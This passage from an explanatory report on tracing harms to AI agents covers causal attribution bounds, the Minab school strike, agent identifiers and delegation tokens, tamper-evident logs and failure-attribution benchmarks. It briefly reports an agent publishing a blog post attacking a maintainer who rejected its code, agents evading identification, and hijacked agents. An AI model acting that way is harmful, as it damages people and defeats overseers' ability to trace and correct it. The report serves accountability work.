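Suppose that 4% of companies cut jobs in a normal month and that a false report raises this to 6%. Among 1,000 companies, 40 would cut jobs without the report and 60 would with it. At one extreme, the 60 include all 40 companies that would have cut jobs anyway. The report then made the difference for only 20 of the 60, so the probability that it caused the cuts at any one of them is one third. At the other extreme, the report prevented cuts at all 40, perhaps by prompting investors to rescue them, and caused cuts at 60 different companies, so the probability is 1. The data are consistent with both extremes and with any probability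 in between.

In general, let p1 be the chance of the outcome with the action and p0 the chance without it. The bounds are:

- Lower bound: (p1 − p0) / p1, or 0 if that is negative
- Upper bound: (1 − p0) / p1, or 1 if that is greater than 1

With 6% and 4%, the lower bound is 0.02/0.06, or one third. The upper formula gives 0.96/0.06, or 16, so the upper bound is 1.

These formulas assume exogeneity, which here means that the companies hit by false reports would otherwise have been as likely to cut jobs as the rest. Choosing the companies at random would guarantee this. Even a perfect experiment would not narrow the range between one third and 1, because it shows how many companies cut jobs under each condition, but not which would have cut them under both.

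A second assumption, monotonicity, is that the action never prevents the outcome. Here it means that no company keeps its staff because of a false report. This rules out the rescued companies, so the probability of necessity is exactly one third. Monotonicity is plausible for a poison but harder to defend for agents' actions in a market, where a price fall that ruins one company may attract a buyer for another.

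Agents that spread false reports probably don't choose companies at random, so exogeneity may fail too. Tian and Pearl's more general bounds do without it by combining two kinds of data. One is an experiment, or some other trustworthy estimate of what would happen if nobody acted. The other is a record of what happened when agents chose their own targets. According to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), the general bounds assume nothing about the underlying causal structure beyond consistency with both sets of data. Let R be the overall rate of the outcome, R0 the rate if nobody had acted, J the share of cases with both the action and the outcome, and N the share with neither. The bounds become:

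- Lower bound: (R − R0) / J, or 0 if that is negative
- Upper bound: (1 − R0 − N) / J, or 1 if that is greater than 1

Records of agents' own choices can change an attribution surprisingly. Suppose agents targeted 1,000 of 2,000 companies with false reports, choosing mostly strong ones, and 20 of those cut jobs, compared with 80 of the 1,000 they left alone. If 4% of all the companies, or 80, would have cut jobs with no reports, the 80 that the agents left alone account for all of them. None of the 20 targeted companies would then have cut jobs without a report, so the probability of necessity is 1, even though the lower rate of cuts among targeted companies makes the reports look harmless or even helpful. The formula gives the same answer, since R is 0.05, R0 is 0.04 and J is 0.01.

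Facts about the companies can also help. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower bounds from additional measurements of each case. Suppose that half the companies in the example with the rise from 4% to 6% are heavily in debt. A false report raises the rate of job cuts from 4% to 10% among the indebted companies and lowers it from 4% to 2% among the others. Of 1,000 companies that suffer a report, 50 indebted ones and 10 others cut jobs. Without the report, only 20 of the indebted companies would have cut jobs, so the report made the difference for at least 30 of the 60. This raises the lower bound from one third to one half. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* narrows the bounds by using an investigator's knowledge of which variables affect which, even if that knowledge is incomplete.

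Evidence about the middle of a chain can also strengthen attribution. In the table's example, the report raised the chance of job cuts from 35% to 51%, so under exogeneity and monotonicity the probability of necessity is 16/51, or 31%. That figure covers every company that had such a report and later cut jobs, including those whose share price never fell. Records might show that the battery maker's price did fall and that its lender did demand repayment. If every link is monotonic and chance affects each link independently, the investigator can then multiply the probabilities of necessity for the three links, which are 80/85, 50/60 and 40/70. The result is 45%, which makes the workers' case stronger but is still below even odds.

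### The comparison with extreme weather

Climate scientists use the same ratio, (p1 − p0) / p1, and call it the fraction of attributable risk. To estimate how much greenhouse gas emissions contributed to a heatwave, they run a climate model many times with today's atmosphere and many times with the atmosphere as it would have been without those emissions. They count how often each set produces a heatwave at least as severe as the real one. If such a heatwave appears in 6% of runs with the emissions and 4% without, the fraction is one third. This fraction describes heatwaves of this severity as a class. Interpreting it as the probability that this particular heatwave would not have happened without the emissions requires the two assumptions above.

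Climate scientists can simulate a world without the cause more credibly than investigators of AI agents can. Their models rest on physical laws that would hold in a world without the emissions, and they can test the models against decades of weather records. Air also doesn't respond to expectations, as people and AI agents can. Climate models still have weaknesses, particularly with small, violent storms, and the fraction depends on how the scientists define the event.

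No comparable laws predict whether a lender would have demanded repayment after a smaller fall in the share price. Traders react to what they expect other traders to do, companies replace their models every few months, and dozens of firms hold the records that might train a simulation. Removing an agent from the story, unlike removing carbon dioxide, also raises the question of what its operator would have done instead. Someone determined to spread a false report could have used another agent or typed it themselves.

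### A human decision between an AI system and a death

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts differ, and there is no final count, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. US officials have told reporters that the missiles were American, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

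The error began long before the war. The school building stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the two by 2016, and that satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as military in the target coding it passed to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

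Much of the later story comes from what officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg, as summarised by Torpey (2026) in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Central Command's planners entered the site and other candidates into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes. Maven returned the site as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag out-of-date records, though it is unclear why. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such team looked at the site before the missiles were launched.

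Maven also used Anthropic's Claude, but accounts of what Claude did there vary. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says it scanned and summarised documents. *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI tools helped generate "points of interest". *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) says the tools generated and ranked targets and matched weapons to them. None of these accounts establishes that Claude processed anything about the school.

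Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played, because the company cannot see how the military uses its models. He also said he thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web fairly objects that he can't know this without knowing how the military used the model. However, no published account suggests that software launched the missiles without human approval.

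Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing shows that its software failed. In an October interview reported in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026), the company's chief technology officer denied that AI picks targets and described targeting as a process.

Whether AI contributed to the deaths is disputed. In March, former military officials and others told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said the compound had probably been on a target list that the military built over decades, that people would normally have rechecked it in the last day or two before the strike, and that AI might have noticed the school. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September named excessive trust in Maven as one of several failures, along with bad intelligence and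 old satellite images. Their account deserves more weight because they had worked on the investigation, while Albergotti's sources were partly describing how such reviews usually go. But the accounts are compatible, since some people failed to correct the record and others then trusted software to catch such failures.

To decide whether Maven made a difference, an overseer has to ask what Central Command would have done without it. The command might have struck the school anyway, since the false label came from the intelligence agency, not Maven. Errors of this kind also happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and O'Connor notes that investigators blamed human error.

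Maven's speed may still have contributed to the strike on the school. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said that this pace left less time for further checks. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for one day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, staff time has dropped from four hours per strike to about 14 seconds. These figures cover planning, and other staff may have checked that the targets were lawful. But without Maven, the planners would probably have had to choose fewer targets for the first day or start earlier, and either change might have spared the school.

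Investigators could test one part of this directly. After the strike, according to a person familiar with the work, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The Pentagon could run these features on the Minab file as it stood on February 27. If they flagged the school, the lack of such a check would be a much more plausible cause, although someone would still have had to act on the warning. A full rerun would be harder because the Pentagon has since replaced Anthropic's models.

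The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News. This finding reduces the doubt at the other end of the chain. If it is right, the deaths did not result from a stray missile or an attack on the base next door, and the false label matters much more. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected its report.

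A causal chain can continue through a human decision. If the person who approved the strike would not have done so without Maven's recommendation, the recommendation made a difference, however freely that person chose. Courts sometimes relieve an earlier party of liability because of a later human choice, but this rule about proximate cause doesn't change what would have happened. Tracing the outcome to the software therefore requires knowing how much the reviewers' decisions depended on it. An organisation can measure this by giving similar reviewers the same files with and without a recommendation, and by including some targets it knows to be wrong. If reviewers approve the wrong targets nearly as often as the correct ones, their approval adds little protection, and the system's output largely determines what happens.

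### Feedback and small contributions

Feedback can make an action's effect grow instead of shrink. When agent A sells, the price falls, which leads agent B to sell, and A then sells again in response. Such loops contributed to the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. An investigator can turn a loop into a chain by treating each order as a separate event with its own time, so that A's first sale is a cause of B's sale and B's sale is a cause of A's second.

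Suppose one agent sells 10,000 shares, and each round of sales leads other agents to sell 90% as many again. The sales add up to 100,000 shares. None of the later sales would have happened without the first, so the but-for test attributes the whole amount to the agent that began it. But if the others had responded at a rate of 50%, the total would have been 20,000. Both the first sale and the strength of the response are causes, and a report that names only one of them would be misleading.

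Feedback also magnifies measurement errors. If the investigator knows only that the response rate was between 85% and 95%, the total could be anywhere from about 67,000 to 200,000 shares.

When many agents each contribute slightly to an outcome, an investigator may be able to establish their combined effect but not the effect of any one agent. Suppose a share price normally moves by about 1% a day, and 100 agents each push it down by 0.05%. Together they lower it by 5%, well outside its usual movement. A single agent's 0.05% is far too small to detect, so each operator can truthfully say that no measurement shows its agent did any harm.

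The calculation changes if the lender demands repayment only once enough agents have sold. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. If the other 99 agents sell, the last agent's sale has a 1% chance of causing the loss of 300 jobs, which is an expected loss of three jobs. The investigator may later learn that 60 sales were enough, in which case no single sale changed the outcome. The last agent's operator still took the 1% risk, so a regulator who judges decisions by what operators knew at the time has reason to care about that sale.

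For harms like these, it makes sense to ask first what would have happened if a whole group of agents had not sold. The group could be all 100 agents, one firm's 40, or every agent that runs on the same model. If the agents on one model sold because it tends to treat unconfirmed reports as true, a model that did this less often might have prevented the crash, even though no single operator could have.

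## Identifiers that link an action to an agent and its operator

An overseer has to know which 40 trading agents belonged to a firm before asking what would have happened if they had not sold. An agent identifier is a label or credential that links an action to a particular agent and, in some designs, to its operator. People leave similar links when they log in to a website or pay by card, but a login doesn't show whether the owner or an agent was using the account, as with the forum account in the invented case.

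### What an identifier can name

An identifier could name a model, a running agent, an operator or a user. The user is the person the agent serves, and is often also the operator. They differ when, for example, a bank runs an agent that takes instructions from its customers.

| The identifier names | What an overseer can do with it | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Look for other agents with the same fault | Which of thousands of agents acted, and for whom |
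| The running agent | Separate its actions from those of other agents, and suspend it alone | Who set it running, unless a register links the two |
| The operator | Question or sue whoever set the agent running | Which of the operator's agents acted |
| The user | Ask whether that person wanted the action | Whether the person or an agent carried it out |

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues argue that running agents, which they call instances, should have identifiers. They compare these to the serial numbers on consumer products, which help with recalls and with deciding who is liable. User accounts only separate one user's activity from another's, and a system's documentation doesn't distinguish its instances. If a customer complains about an agent, or an outsider hijacks one, an investigator needs to know which instance was involved. In the invented case, a firm whose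 40 agents trade through one account could not tell from the account which of them had reacted to the false report.

Chan and other colleagues had already proposed identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. Chan's later paper *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes further uses. An identifier could let a provider stop a harmful agent and leave the others alone, just as an administrator can stop one program using the number the operating system gave it. If an agent starts helper agents, their identifiers could also link back to it. According to the paper, some existing credentials could help, such as the API keys (passwords for software) that agents use to reach online services, but IP addresses, which identify connections to the internet, are less reliable for picking out one agent.

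### A signed web request, step by step

The simplest identifier on the web is the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to each site giving its name, such as Chrome, and version number. It is easy to fake because any program can send any name. Some services publish the IP addresses their agents use, but cloud companies own many of those addresses and rent them to one customer after another.

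A digital signature is much harder to fake. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a scheme, known as Web Bot Auth, for signing the requests that agents and other bots send to websites. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, and Sandor Major works at Google. Suppose the false report about the battery maker came from an agent on a service that uses their scheme. The request to publish it would go through these steps:

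1. The service creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its website.
2. The agent's software prepares the request and lists the parts that the signature will cover. These must include the forum's domain name or the full address of the page, the address of the service's public key, and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
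3. The software computes a signature from those parts with the private key and attaches it to the request.
4. The forum reads the key's address in the request and fetches the public key over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The forum checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if a different private key made the signature or if anyone has changed a part that it covers.
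6. If the check succeeds, the forum can store the key and its address with the post.

A successful check proves that someone with the service's private key signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A service with 10,000 customers might sign all their requests with one key. The forum could take a complaint to the service, which would need its own records to find the customer.

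The signature might not cover the text of the post. The minimum version covers only the forum's domain name, the key's address and the technical details of the signature. To cover the text, the agent has to add a digest, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. Without a digest, the forum could prove that it received a signature from the service, but not that the story about the fire came with it. Anyone who copied the signature could also attach it to a different post on the same forum until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

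An overseer who relies on a signature should therefore check what it covered. The forum should also keep its copy of the public key, because services replace their keys and remove old ones from their websites. Without that copy, an investigator may be unable to verify the signature again six months later.

### Who authorised the agent

A signed request can be traced to a service, but it doesn't show who gave the agent its task. A delegation token can show this. The idea comes from OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act on a person's account in another. When a person lets a calendar app read their email, OAuth gives the app a token with limited permissions, so the app never needs the password.

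Many agents bypass this arrangement and operate websites as if they were the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated the task and the agent that carries it out. Suppose Dana, a fund manager at one of the trading firms, uses an agent numbered 17. If the agent impersonates Dana, a broker's records show only that Dana placed an order, whereas with the recommended token they show that agent 17 placed it for Dana.

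Tobin South and colleagues developed a fuller version in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It adds two tokens to the one that a login service already issues to identify the user. An agent token identifies and describes the agent. A delegation token states that the user authorises this agent to act and specifies what it may do. It also states when the permission expires or how to check whether the user has withdrawn it. The user digitally signs the delegation token so nobody can forge it.

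Dana might authorise agent 17 to sell up to 50,000 of the battery maker's shares before Friday. The broker checks that the delegation token is genuine, that it refers to Dana's token and the agent's, and that the order is within the delegation token's limits. If agent 17 tries to sell 60,000 shares, the broker can refuse. If Dana later denies letting an agent trade, the broker can produce the signed token.

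The token doesn't prove that Dana wanted this sale. Similarly, permission to post on a forum covers false reports as well as true ones. South and colleagues suggest that a token could include a summary of the agent's goal, mainly so that websites can direct the agent to the right place. An overseer could also compare that summary with what the agent did.

Suppose agent 17 asks agent 42, which belongs to another company, to carry out the sale. If agent 17 hands over its own token, the broker will record the wrong agent. A better token would record that Dana authorised agent 17 and that agent 17 authorised agent 42. It would also limit agent 42 to the permissions agent 17 had, such as selling 10,000 shares before noon. An investigator could then trace the sale back to Dana and see which agent, if either, had exceeded its permissions.

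For this to work, the broker must trust both companies' signatures, and both companies must record the chain in a format the broker can read. OAuth wasn't built for such chains. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that one program connects to one service in a single step. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) makes the same criticism and notes that agents often need to delegate to other agents. No standard format for delegation chains exists, and *AI Identity* reports that both the US standards agency NIST and industry guidelines treat the lack of one as an obstacle to business adoption. A chain is therefore most likely to break where work passes from one company to another, which is also where an investigator has the most trouble getting records.

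### Standards and adoption

Web Bot Auth is still a draft, developed by a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. According to Elimelech, in *web-bot-auth*, the group was due to submit its specifications for approval by April 30, 2026. The group's first version of Meunier and Major's draft dates from September, so the work is running late.

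Some companies already use the scheme. Elimelech reports that Cloudflare checks these signatures for the sites it protects, and OpenAI began signing the requests of its ChatGPT agent in 2025. Meunier and Major had to allow for an older format because existing systems still send it, which is further evidence that the scheme is in use. But they say most web requests have no signature.

NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project in February. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would look for ways to trace an action to the agent that performed it, and then to the human who granted the permissions. The project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth. The proposal drew more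 than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

Payment companies have a more immediate reason to identify agents, because somebody has to bear the cost of a disputed purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signed web requests to let a shop check that Visa has approved an agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced a month earlier, also records what the shopper agreed to. Shoppers who are present sign a "cart mandate" that lists the items and the price, while those who leave the agent to buy something later sign an "intent mandate" that sets limits in advance. In a dispute, these records help show whether the shopper approved the purchase or the agent exceeded its instructions.

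Google named more than 60 supporting organisations at launch, but that number is weak evidence of how many purchases use the protocol. In November 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale. That judgement remains reasonable because the main web standard is unfinished and NIST's project is still at the proposal stage.

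### Amazon v. Perplexity

A website can block an agent it recognises, which gives some companies a reason not to identify theirs. This conflict led to Amazon's lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity, whose web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in the user-agent string, and to keep to the public parts of the site.

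In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) accused the company of deliberately evading identification. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity falsely labels the assistant's activity as coming from Google Chrome (complaint quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork). Such a label can have an innocent reason. Meunier and Major point out that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, may need to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly. With a signature, it could keep that label and still identify itself.

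A district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted it on August 4. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and the browser then communicates directly with Amazon. The federal anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

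On September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Neither decision settled whether a shopping agent must identify itself. The August ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in the anti-hacking law and a similar California law, and it leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms of service against users.

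Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment details. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, so it has reasons beyond security for wanting to recognise them.

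Comet's requests come from the customer's own browser and account, so Amazon's records identify the right customer but may not show an overseer whether the customer or the assistant chose the product. Any records Perplexity kept could show this, because the screenshots and instructions passed through its servers. The court concluded that the user accessed Amazon, but that is an interpretation of a statute and doesn't establish who made each choice.

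### A visible name and an unknown operator

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had a public identity, MJ Rathbun, and used the account name crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Willison (2026) reports that the account offered matplotlib a small speed improvement in response to a request labelled as suitable for newcomers. Shambaugh rejected it because the task was open only to humans, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The account replied with a link to the blog post attacking him. Willison concluded from this reply and the crustacean emoji on the account's profile that the agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents.

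The account name linked the code, the reply and the blog post to one another but not to a person, so The Shamblog described the agent as "of unknown ownership". GitHub may hold an email address and IP addresses for the account, but a careful person can sign up with a disposable email address and a connection that hides their location.

Signed requests alone would not have solved this. The operator could have put a public key on a new, anonymous website, and every signature would have been valid. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon one web address and set up another. A signature can show that the same party has come back, but somebody has to verify who that party is. GitHub could have done so by requiring a delegation token from a login service that had checked the user's identity, but few people would welcome an identity check just to offer free help with software.

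### Unregistered agents and stolen keys

Someone who plans to push down a share price with a false report is unlikely to register the agent that posts it. A forum could refuse unsigned requests, but ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, so the rule would also shut out human visitors. If the forum exempts humans, a dishonest agent can pose as one. Meunier and Major warn that a site can't learn anything about the sender from a missing signature. The overseer then has to look for signs of automation in the agent's behaviour.

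Identifiers are still useful because many harmful agents belong to operators who aren't trying to hide. For example, the Philadelphia police could have traced the false tip about unsolved murders to Anthropic on the day it arrived if it had carried a signature and someone had checked it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also predicts that businesses that deal with agents will demand more information from identifiers as agents take on more complex work. If brokers accepted orders only from registered agents, an unregistered agent could still spread the false report, but its operator would find it harder to use an agent to profit from the fall in price.

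A thief who steals a company's private key can sign requests in its name, so the records will point to an innocent party. The company can remove the matching public key from its website, but other sites will accept the stolen key until they refresh their copies. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, a site may keep its copy for a day. Their scheme has no quicker way to cancel a key. Short expiry times, such as the one minute that Elimelech says Cloudflare recommends, limit what a thief can do with a copied signature, but they don't stop someone who has the key from making new signatures.

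*AI Identity* describes a defence in which a secure vault holds the credentials and gives agents only references to them, so an attacker who tricks an agent into revealing what it knows doesn't get the key. But the attacker may not need the key. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could manipulate an agent into acting for them, for example by transferring money. The signature and the delegation token would then both be genuine, though the instruction came from an outsider. A valid signature is strong evidence of which key an agent used but much weaker evidence of whose decision it carried out, so an investigator needs the agent's action log to settle whose decision it was.

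### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. No provider sees the requests sent to it, and the operator can delete any code that adds an identifier. A rule requiring all models to attach identifiers would therefore be unenforceable for open-weight models.

A rule aimed at operators has a better chance, because even an agent on a private computer relies on other companies for an internet connection, usually for accounts, and sometimes for a way to pay. *Visibility into AI Agents* considers how suppliers of computing power and online services could apply its measures when people run agents themselves. A cloud company, for instance, normally knows who pays for a server and could pass on a complaint. An agent that runs on a home computer and uses only free accounts would escape most such checks.

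The difficulty would remain even if every model stayed under its provider's control, because an operator could still spread an agent's requests across several companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

### Privacy and pseudonyms

An identifier that tracks an agent across sites can also track the agent's user. Someone might send an agent to read about an illness, look for a new job and contact a journalist. If all three sites receive the same identifier, anyone who obtains their records can connect the visits. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

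Meunier and Major advise services to use keys that represent a company or a role, because sites could use a key tied to one person to track that person. They also discourage long-lived identifiers that are the same everywhere. This advice protects the customers of large services, whose requests are mixed with thousands of others under the same key. It does less for people who run their own agents, since all the traffic under their key is theirs.

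Pseudonymous credentials can keep operators accountable without naming them to every site. An operator proves their identity once to an issuer, such as a bank, and receives a credential from which their software can create a different pseudonym for each site. A site can check that a verified operator is behind the agent and can recognise the same pseudonym on later visits. Two sites cannot tell from the pseudonyms that they are dealing with the same operator.

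Designs differ in whether anyone can reveal the name behind a pseudonym. The cryptographers David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. With a group signature, anyone can check that some member of a group signed a message, but only a designated party can find out which member. If GitHub had required such signatures, Shambaugh would have seen only a pseudonym, but a court could have ordered the designated party to name the operator.

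That party's power to identify operators would be dangerous, because a government might abuse it or a thief might steal it. One safeguard is to divide the power between two organisations, so that neither can identify anyone alone. If nobody can reveal an operator's name, a site can still ban that operator permanently, provided each operator can have only one pseudonym there. But the 300 workers in the invented case would not know whom to sue.

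Pseudonyms could also ease the conflict between shops and the makers of shopping agents. A shop could check that an agent had an accountable operator without learning whether it came from Perplexity, Meta or another company, so it could not single out a rival's product. The shop could still block every visitor that identified itself as an agent.

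## Action logs and the reconstruction of events

A delegation token can show that agent 17 had Dana's permission to sell the battery maker's shares, but not what the agent had read before it sold them. To learn that, an investigator needs the agent's action log, a time-ordered record of its inputs, tool calls, outputs and delegations.

### What a log entry should hold

Suppose agent 17 reads the false report about the fire and asks agent 42, which belongs to another company, to sell 10,000 shares. Put together, the two companies' logs might look like this:

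| Time | Agent and model version | Task (parent task) | Input | Tool call | Result | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | 17, model P 3.1 | T1 (none) | Dana's instruction to watch the news | Open the investors' forum | Post 881, reporting a fire | Dana's token |
| 10:02:14 | 17, model P 3.1 | T1 (none) | Post 881 | Ask agent 42 to sell 10,000 shares | Agent 42 accepts | Dana's token |
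| 10:02:15 | 42, model Q 2.0 | T2 (T1) | Agent 17's request | Send the order to the broker | Order 5530 filled | Token from agent 17, under Dana's |
| 10:02:17 | 17, model P 3.1 | T1 (none) | Agent 42's confirmation | Send Dana a message | Delivered | Dana's token |

An investigator can work backwards from order 5530. Agent 42 placed the order as part of task T2, whose parent is T1, so the sale began with Dana's task and not with one of agent 42's other customers. Post 881 was among agent 17's inputs when it asked for the sale. The result column shows that the broker accepted the order, which a log of tool calls alone would not show, because a tool call is only a request. The investigator needs the model version to know which model to use in a rerun.

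Many logs keep what agents wrote but not what they read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this missing information affects investigations, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. They gave an AI investigator each run's log and the correct answer to the task, and asked which agent had caused the failure and at what step. With complete logs, it named the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it named the right agent in 54% and the right step in 17%. In Dana's case, a log without inputs would show that agent 17 asked for a sale, but not whether the forum post, Dana or a hijacker's message had prompted the request.

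*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that developers record the inputs and outputs of the software around the model, such as filters and the code that assembles prompts. It also proposes recording each tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before and after the agent uses the tool.

### Joining records across companies

The rows in the table come from two companies, so an investigator needs a way to match them. Engineers who run large websites have a similar problem when one click sets off work on dozens of servers. They solve it with a trace identifier, a random number that the software creates when a task starts and passes along with every request the task leads to. Each program copies the number into its own log, together with a number for its own task and one for the parent task. A search for the trace identifier then finds every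 entry, and the parent numbers show who delegated to whom.

Timestamps can't reliably establish the sequence of events. If the clock at agent 42's company ran two seconds slow, its log would date the order at 10:02:13, a second before agent 17 asked for it. The parent numbers would still put the two events in the right sequence. Trace identifiers could also help providers, which often can't tell which requests belong to the same agent session. An operator's software could attach the identifier to every request it sends to the model.

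The link breaks if agent 42's company discards the identifier and creates its own, but an investigator can restore the link if either company recorded both identifiers. A broker's system may have no field for a trace identifier. In that case, an order number such as 5530 can serve instead if it appears in both the agent's log and the broker's.

A public web page breaks the link between traces more thoroughly. The agent that wrote the false report had its own trace identifier, but the forum published only the text. Every trading agent that read the post started a new trace or continued an unrelated one. To connect the report to the sales, a regulator would have to obtain each investment firm's logs and search them for the address of post 881. No firm could do this alone, because none has the others' logs.

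A trace identifier is also easy to fake, since any program can copy one into its requests. Only a signature shows who sent a request, so an investigator should treat a matching identifier as a lead to check against the signatures and the other company's records.

### Making later changes visible

After the crash, agent 17's operator might be tempted to edit its log. A hash chain makes such changes visible. It relies on a hash function, which computes the same kind of digest that can protect the text of a signed web request. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two texts that share a digest. In a hash chain, each entry includes the digest of the entry before:

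- Digest 1 = hash of entry 1
- Digest 2 = hash of entry 2 and digest 1
- Digest 3 = hash of entry 3 and digest 2

If the operator changes entry 2 so that agent 17 appears to have asked for 1,000 shares instead of 10,000, the entry's hash will no longer match the copy of digest 2 stored in entry 3. Anyone who recalculates the chain will see the mismatch.

But the operator could also recalculate digest 2 and every digest after it, producing a chain with no mismatches. The defence is to give the latest digest to an outsider, such as a regulator, at regular intervals. The outsider can't read the log from the digest, but any later change to the entries that digest covers will produce one that doesn't match the copy on file. The operator can still alter or delete entries made since the last deposit, but if it deposits a digest every minute, it has at most a minute to do so.

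A hash chain can't prove that the entries were true or complete when the software wrote them, because a chain of false entries passes every check. The operator's software could have recorded 1,000 shares in the first place, or left out the request to agent 42. The operator could also run a second agent that keeps no log.

A log is more reliable if the agent has no control over it. Chen and colleagues recorded their runs with a separate program that sat between the agents and the model and copied everything that passed through. An operator could still tamper with such a program, so the best check is a record that somebody else made. The broker's record of a 10,000-share sale would expose a false entry of 1,000, and agent 42's log would expose the missing request.

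### Finding the agent and the step

Even an accurate log can be too long for a person to read. The 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) average 156 steps. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), the median log has 286,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about as much text as two novels. Researchers therefore use language models to read the logs and identify the agent and step that made a task fail.

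Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and other institutions created the standard test in 2025, a dataset called Who&When. It contains 184 logs of tasks that teams of agents failed, mostly questions they had to research. Of these logs, 58 came from Magentic-One, a team designed by people, and 126 came from teams assembled automatically by a program called CaptainAgent. Experts marked the decisive error in each log, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have let the task succeed.

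The Who&When researchers tried three ways of using a language model to find the error in a log. The model could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found the error, or repeatedly decide which half of the remaining log contained the error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares these with random guessing and with its own method, EMFA. None of the methods had access to the correct answers to the tasks.

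| Method | Right agent, designed team | Right step, designed team | Right agent, assembled teams | Right step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
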